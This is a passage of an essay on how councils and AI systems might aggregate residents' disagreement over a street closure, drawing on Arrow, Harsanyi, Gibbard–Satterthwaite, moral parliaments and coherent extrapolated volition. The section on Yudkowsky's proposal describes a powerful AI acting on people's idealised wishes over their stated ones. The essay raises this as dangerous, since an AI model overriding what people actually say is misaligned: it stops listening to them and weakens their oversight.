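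### Disagreement that isn't there

A system designed to preserve disagreement can also report disagreement that isn't there. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested open and proprietary models and found that they overestimated the number of distinct opinions in a set of arguments. They also misread concessions, in which a writer grants one point before making another. For example, a model could count "Close it if you must, but my mother's carer comes by car" as one vote for closure and another against, and so report two residents who disagree instead of one with a condition.

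Asking for every reasonable view can have a similar effect. If nobody on the street wants to leave it open but a summary includes that option anyway, the committee will think it has to satisfy people who oppose closing the street. Sorensen and colleagues warn about this false balance and suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that the models of 2024 struggled to do this.

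The risk of exaggerating disagreement is greatest when a model speaks for groups with a reputation for disagreeing. Anthropic found that Americans' views on AI differed little by party, region or education on most questions. Job loss was the most common fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%), and 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans wanted the government involved in AI. Suppose a model puts support for government involvement at 95% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, its overall figure of 73.5% is exactly right, but it has widened the gap from 11 points to 43. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend including questions on which groups are known to agree. A model that follows stereotypes will show a gap on those questions, but it might score well on a test made up only of divisive ones.

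However, two groups can have similar percentages even when people within each group disagree. The share of people worried about job loss ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, so in every state at least 29% did not report that worry. Americans are divided on the question, but not much along party lines. Some of the consensus also depends on broad wording. While 71% of Americans wanted the government to be involved in AI, a majority supported more than a minimal role in only two of eight specific areas, privacy and child safety.

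Anthropic reports that the disagreement it did find was mostly about how strongly people held their views. A record of who is for and against would miss such differences. On the street, all 100 residents could say they want less traffic, and a summary that reported a consensus would be true. Yet for 88 of them closure is a matter of comfort, while for the other 12 the exemptions determine whether they can leave home.

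## What should happen when a single decision has to be made?

The council can record the residents' disagreement carefully, but it still has to decide whether to close the street. If it keeps collecting views instead, the traffic stays, which suits none of the residents who asked for less of it. The best argument for consensus is that people who share a street need one answer, and they will probably live with it more easily if they have agreed on it.

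But a statement everyone agrees on, such as "we want a safer street", fits both plans. If residents still disagree after the letters and meetings, somebody has to choose a plan by some rule, and different rules can give different results.

### Which decisions do people share?

Some decisions don't need one answer for everyone, even if they seem to. A chatbot that talks to two residents separately doesn't need a single view of the closure. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes systems with several reward models, each fitted to a different part of the population. Such a system can give the two residents different answers.

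A street barrier has to be the same for everyone, but permits to drive past it can go to some residents and not others. The exemptions therefore turn part of one shared decision into 12 smaller ones, each about whether a particular person may drive to her door. The matter still concerns the other 88 residents, because they notice the extra cars.

The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that letting people settle personal matters for themselves can conflict with respecting what everybody prefers. Suppose the council is giving away a garden gnome, and will throw it away if nobody takes it. One resident would most like it thrown away, but would rather hide it in his own garden than see it in his neighbour's. She would most like it in his garden, next in her own, and least of all thrown away. If each decides about their own garden, he refuses the gnome and she takes it, although both would have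 preferred him to have it. Treating a matter as personal means letting people's own choices stand even in a case like this.

### Three rules for one street

For the shared part of the decision, three common rules give two different answers.

| Rule | Full closure | Closure with exemptions | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88 votes | 12 votes | Full closure |
| Highest average utility | 5.28 | 5.60 | Exemptions |
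| Best worst case | 0 for the worst-off resident | 5 for the worst-off resident | Exemptions |

Now suppose the council decides that it put the 12 residents' numbers on too large a scale and halves them, so 0 and 10 become 0 and 5. The residents still prefer exemptions and would still accept the same gambles. But the average for exemptions falls to 5.00 while full closure stays at 5.28, so the highest-average rule now picks full closure.

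Halving the scale doesn't affect the worst-case rule, but adding a constant, which also looks harmless, can. If the council adds 10 to both of the 12 residents' original numbers, their utilities become 10 and 20. The other 88 residents are then the worst off, with 6 from full closure and 5 from exemptions, so the worst-case rule switches to full closure. Both averages rise by 1.2, so their order doesn't change.

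Averaging requires the council to compare the size of one person's gain with another's, and the worst-case rule requires it to know who is worse off. Majority voting needs neither comparison, but it counts every preference as equally strong.

One popular fix is to rescale everyone's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. With only two plans, full closure then averages 0.88 and exemptions 0.12, the same as their vote shares. Rescaling gives residents an equal say by discarding the information about how much each has at stake, which averaging was meant to use.

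A council can't measure feelings on a common scale, but it can find out that one resident will miss hospital appointments and another will hear a few more cars. Such facts support a rough comparison, though not one precise enough to distinguish 5.28 from 5.60. The economist Kenneth Arrow's objection to adding people's utilities together therefore seems too pessimistic for a case like this. He thought the sum made no sense, because nobody can say how much stronger one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite one.

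### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

John Harsanyi, another economist, argued in the 1950s that we should add people's utilities. When the number of people is fixed, the plan with the highest total also has the highest average. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the main argument with little mathematics. It has three premises:

- Each person's evaluation of risky options follows expected utility theory, so a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
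- The moral evaluation of risky options follows the same theory.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Suppose Ann and Bob each want a parking bay and care only about their own. In one coin toss, heads gives both of them a bay and tails gives neither of them one. In another, heads gives a bay only to Ann and tails only to Bob. Each person has a 50% chance of a bay either way, so by the third premise the two tosses are equally good. If V is the moral value of an outcome, then:

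½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob)

If we set V(neither) to 0, then V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob), so the total value is a sum with one term for each person.

Someone who cares about equality can reject the third premise for gambles like these. The first toss treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands, while the second always leaves one of them without a bay.

In the best-known objection, Sen grants the premises but questions what the utilities measure. They represent how people evaluate gambles, and they may not be proportional to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, total utility is only about 3.16, although total well-being is the same. Following the theorem would then mean giving priority to people who are badly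 off, which isn't the same as maximising total well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the argument for maximising well-being needs the extra assumption that utility rises in a straight line with well-being. Under that assumption, a double-or-nothing bet on someone's well-being is exactly as good for her as keeping what she has, which few people would accept at first sight. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend the theorem's importance in another way. They start from a separate utilitarian ranking of options without risk and prove that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must evaluate outcomes by a weighted version of the sum used in that ranking.

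The weights still matter, since the 12 residents' original numbers and the halved ones fit Harsanyi's premises equally well. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being. But applying it requires being able to tell when two people have the same level. Harsanyi answered that anyone who accepts his premises has to act as if they were comparing people, even when the facts don't settle the comparison. A council that picks exemptions because of the average has in effect made such a comparison and should tell residents what it was.

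### Rankings that go round in a circle

Arrow wanted to know what a group could do with rankings alone. Suppose three residents rank the two closure plans and the open street like this:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full closure | Exemptions | Open street |
| 2 | Exemptions | Open street | Full closure |
| 3 | Open street | Full closure | Exemptions |

Two of the three prefer full closure to exemptions, two prefer exemptions to the open street, and two prefer the open street to full closure, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the council votes between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins. An official who sets the order of the votes can therefore get any result.

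Arrow proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet together when there are more than two options:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
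- **Weak Pareto:** if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no person whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Pairwise majority voting violates the second condition. The Borda count violates the last one, so adding a weak design for the square could change the winner.

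### Writing to influence the result

People may also misstate their rankings to get the result they want. When 60 people ranked the three designs for the square A, B, C and 40 ranked them B, C, A, the Borda count put B first. If 21 of the 60 falsely rank B last, submitting A, C, B, then B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.595. A's score stays at 0.6, so their favourite, A, wins.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that almost no voting rule can prevent this. If a rule accepts every possible ranking, always picks one winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, then either it always picks the same person's favorite among the possible winners, or a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

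A system that reads residents' letters may turn each one into a ranking or a set of scores, and writers can word their letters to influence the result. Suppose the council averages the utilities that a language model infers. If four of the 88 residents write that full closure would transform their lives and that exemptions would ruin everything, and the model raises their scores for full closure from 6 to 10 and lowers their scores for exemptions from 5 to 0, full closure wins by 5.44 to 5.40. Under the worst-case rule, one such letter turns a clear win for exemptions into a tie. Counting how many people favor each option makes exaggeration useless, but it rewards people for sending several letters under different names, which is easy with a chatbot.

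The council can respond by giving weight to claims it can check. It can confirm that a resident has a carer who drives, but not that she finds engine noise unbearable. However, the residents with the most at stake then have to supply proof. Keeping the rule secret would also make it harder to exploit, but residents couldn't object to a rule they didn't know about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes training language models on human feedback as a similar hidden ballot, and treats manipulation as one of its main research themes.

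### What the theorems leave open

Arrow's theorem proves much less than the political scientist William Riker took it to show, which was that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. The theorem shows that a method that must handle every possible set of rankings will sometimes fail one of the other conditions. It doesn't apply to a choice between only two plans, and it doesn't imply that real groups often have cyclical preferences. If residents can agree to order the plans by how many cars each lets in, and everybody likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences don't form a cycle.

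Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and accepted that they don't suit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that methods based on grades or comparisons between people's utilities can also avoid his impossibility result, because they use more information than rankings provide.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show that lying usually helps the voter. In the example of the square, 21 people had to guess how everyone else would vote and then coordinate for it to work. Both theorems apply only when rankings are combined, so a council can store a hundred incompatible rankings without contradiction.

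### Lotteries and divided budgets

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers only voting rules that don't use chance, so a lottery can avoid its conclusion. If the council draws one resident's ballot at random and adopts the favourite plan on it, nobody gains by lying about her favourite. Full closure would have an 88% chance of being chosen and exemptions 12%. This gives the minority a chance, but the council might carry out a plan that one resident wants and everybody else hates.

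A maximal lottery, like Nash learning, uses a random mix of options that no alternative beats on average. In the three-resident cycle, it gives each plan a probability of one third. This settles the cycle without favouring whoever sets the order of the votes. But when one option beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so it doesn't protect a group that always loses. It would impose full closure on the 12, just as a majority vote would.

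Halpern and colleagues note another weakness of maximal lotteries. Adding an exact copy of an option makes no difference to the result, but adding a near-copy can change it, however similar the two options are. This is awkward when a language model writes the options.

Some decisions can be divided instead. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and split their money among charities in proportion to their confidence in the theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. A council could likewise reserve 12% of a street budget for the residents who depend on cars. But if a ramp costs 20% of the budget, that share might buy nothing useful.

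### A parliament of views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea of a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views bargain before they vote. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the idea for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates can trade votes and propose compromises, and then they vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes.

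Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She assigns 40% probability to a theory on which only human welfare counts, which favours the pie, 30% to one on which pigs count but clams don't, 10% to one on which all animals count, and 20% to a ban on pork. She would eat the pie if she followed the theory she thinks most likely, and the clams if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because few delegates would put it first but none would strongly oppose it.

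A council could use the same procedure, giving each view seats in proportion to the number of residents who hold it. Kira's delegates represent her doubt, so a theory should lose seats if there is a good argument against it. But the council's delegates represent people who disagree with each other, and who keep their claim to a say even when someone finds their argument weak.

Suppose the council must also decide whether the square becomes a playground or a car park, and the two groups have these utilities:

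| Option | Each of the 88 | Each of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Full closure | 6 | 0 |
| Closure with exemptions | 5 | 10 |
| Playground | 10 | 4 |
| Car park | 0 | 5 |

If both groups vote for their favourites, full closure and the playground each have an 88% chance. Across both issues, each of the 88 has an expected utility of 14.68, and each of the 12 has 5.32. If the groups instead agree that everybody will vote for exemptions and the playground, each of the 88 gets 5 + 10 = 15 and each of the 12 gets 10 + 4 = 14, so both groups do better. Nobody has to compare utilities between people, because each group only weighs its own gains against its own losses.

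The deal depends on the lottery. Under majority rule, the 88 would win both votes and get 16, so they would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord want to keep the incentive to bargain without the risk that an unpopular option wins by chance. They suggest that delegates negotiate as if a lottery would follow, while the option with the most votes actually wins. This works when the delegates are imagined or simulated, but real residents would soon notice that no lottery takes place.

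### Problems with the parliament

A parliament can produce the same cycles as the three residents. If it takes one issue at a time, it may also miss trades that would have helped every side. Considering all the issues together solves this but makes the bargaining too complicated to carry out. Newberry and Ord acknowledge both problems and say that specifying the ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

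Software could do some of the bargaining. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) discusses an AI system that simulates a parliament of stakeholders with different values and follows the parliament's decisions, but warns that this wouldn't guarantee good results. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt for a language model to list everyone involved and the possible actions, consider what each person would consent to, and work out what they would agree on. Looking for compromises this way takes little effort. But a model's prediction that a resident would consent doesn't mean she has, and if the model leaves carers off its list, the simulated agreement won't take their interests into account.

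The lottery can also reward people who want to do harm. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life terrible, and a terrible future is 100 times as bad as a good one is good. If a random person's wishes decide the future, the expected value for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept a deal that gave them nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in exchange for not doing harm. A parliament therefore needs to set limits, before the bargaining starts, on what a winning delegate may do.

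### Acting where people's better-informed wishes agree

The procedures so far take people's views as they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wish they were. It should do so only where these idealised wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's volition is to get box B.

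Yudkowsky names three things that make a volition hard to work out:

- **Spread** is unpredictability, for example when Fred might develop in several directions.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, wishes cohere when many people's volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly oppose them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Yudkowsky also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. Where people's wishes diverge, the AI should leave options open. If the uncertainty is too great, it should stop or ask a programmer instead of guessing. Yudkowsky was revising parts of the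 scheme as he wrote it, and came to think the rules about how much agreement is needed might not belong in the first version.

Agreement of this kind might be enough to decide what to do about the street. If the 88 residents met the 12 and saw what full closure would do to them, most might gladly give up one point of comfort. But they might not, and the main objection to the whole proposal is that people's wishes may not converge, however much they learn. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical game ends. More knowledge wouldn't necessarily bring their aims together. The order in which people meet new arguments may also affect what they end up wanting.

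Arbital replies that the AI only has to act where people agree. Nearly everyone would want protection from being killed by a rogue machine, and the AI can let people choose their own pizza toppings. Finding no agreement at all would suggest that the method of working out what people want is poor. Acting only on agreement makes the proposal safer, but it may give no answer when people disagree, as they easily could about a street closure.

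The proposal would be dangerous for a council to use, because a council that told the 12 residents what they would want if they were wiser would no longer be listening to them. Yudkowsky himself warns that, in everyday life, people should not guess at a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

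### When should a view not count?

A council can preserve disagreement without treating every sentence in every letter as a reason to act. Suppose a resident opposes the closure because she thinks ambulances won't be able to get in, when the barrier opens for them. Her wish for a safe street still counts, but the council should tell her how the barrier works and ask again, keeping her first answer on file. She may have another reason for opposing the closure, or she may know that the barrier often jams.

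A wish to harm someone is different, because it may not rest on any mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve wouldn't help Fred, since a calmer Fred would be horrified. That reasoning works only because Fred would change his mind. If he wouldn't, the better reason to refuse is that Steve has a claim not to be killed, whatever Fred wants. Similarly, if a resident supports full closure because it would drive out his disabled neighbours, the council can keep his letter as a warning and give that wish no weight. If he also wants a quieter street, that wish still counts.

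A parliament with one seat for each view would create false balance by giving a lone supporter of the open street as much weight as all 88 people who prefer full closure. Allocating seats by the number of people who hold each view avoids this, but whether the barrier opens for ambulances should not depend on seat counts.

Rights raise the opposite problem, since a small group may have a claim that no vote should override. Methods that use only people's preferences can account for rights only if people care about them. The 12 residents' case may not depend on whether their loss totals 120 points or 60. If people are entitled to reach their own homes, the council should drop full closure from the list before it counts anything.

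### Who draws the lines?

The system's builders draw some of these lines, whether they mean to or not, when they decide what counts as an error or a threat. Yudkowsky thinks programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, but admits they have to choose the starting point. An elected council has a better claim to decide about a street, because residents can vote it out. Courts are better placed to protect the 12, since judges don't need the votes of the 88. An assembly of residents chosen by lot could set rules for cases the law doesn't cover.

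In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that language models should help people find information, state their views and understand each other, but leave the judgment in formal democratic decisions to people. In the street example, a model could flag a letter as mistaken or malicious, but a named official should decide what follows, and the writer should be able to appeal.

A belief should lose its weight because of evidence that anyone can examine, while a wish should lose its weight because of what it would do to somebody else. The fact that most people find a view offensive isn't a good enough reason to discount it in either case, because the majority could then remove the views that the record was meant to protect.

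People will disagree about these rules too, but they may agree more easily before anyone knows the results. Arbital gives the analogy of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Averaging their figures would satisfy neither, but both can accept an experiment. The council could likewise publish its rule, and its grounds for discounting a letter, before opening any letters.

### Asking again, waiting and choosing what can be undone

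If the council doesn't have to make a final choice yet, it can ask residents again after they have had a chance to talk. According to Enríquez and colleagues, people in organised deliberation tend to learn more about the issue, change some of their views and become readier to accept results they didn't want. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, so everyone on a street of 100 could take part. As with the Habermas Machine, the council should keep the answers from before the discussion.

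Asking again helps less when everybody already understands the plans and the other side's reasons. Waiting then makes sense only if something will change, such as new traffic figures arriving. Waiting also keeps the street open, which preserves access for the 12 but leaves the other 88 with the traffic, so a postponement should have an end date.

If the council has to act while it is still unsure, it can prefer a plan it can undo. Suppose it can't decide whether the 12 residents' original numbers or the halved ones are right, and gives each an even chance. Exemptions then average 5.30 and full closure 5.28, which is practically a tie, but exemptions are easier to reverse. The council could start with them, count the cars for six months, ask everyone again, and withdraw the permits if they turn out to be a mistake. If it starts with full closure instead, it can later reopen the street to carers,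 but by then a resident who depended on one may have moved away.
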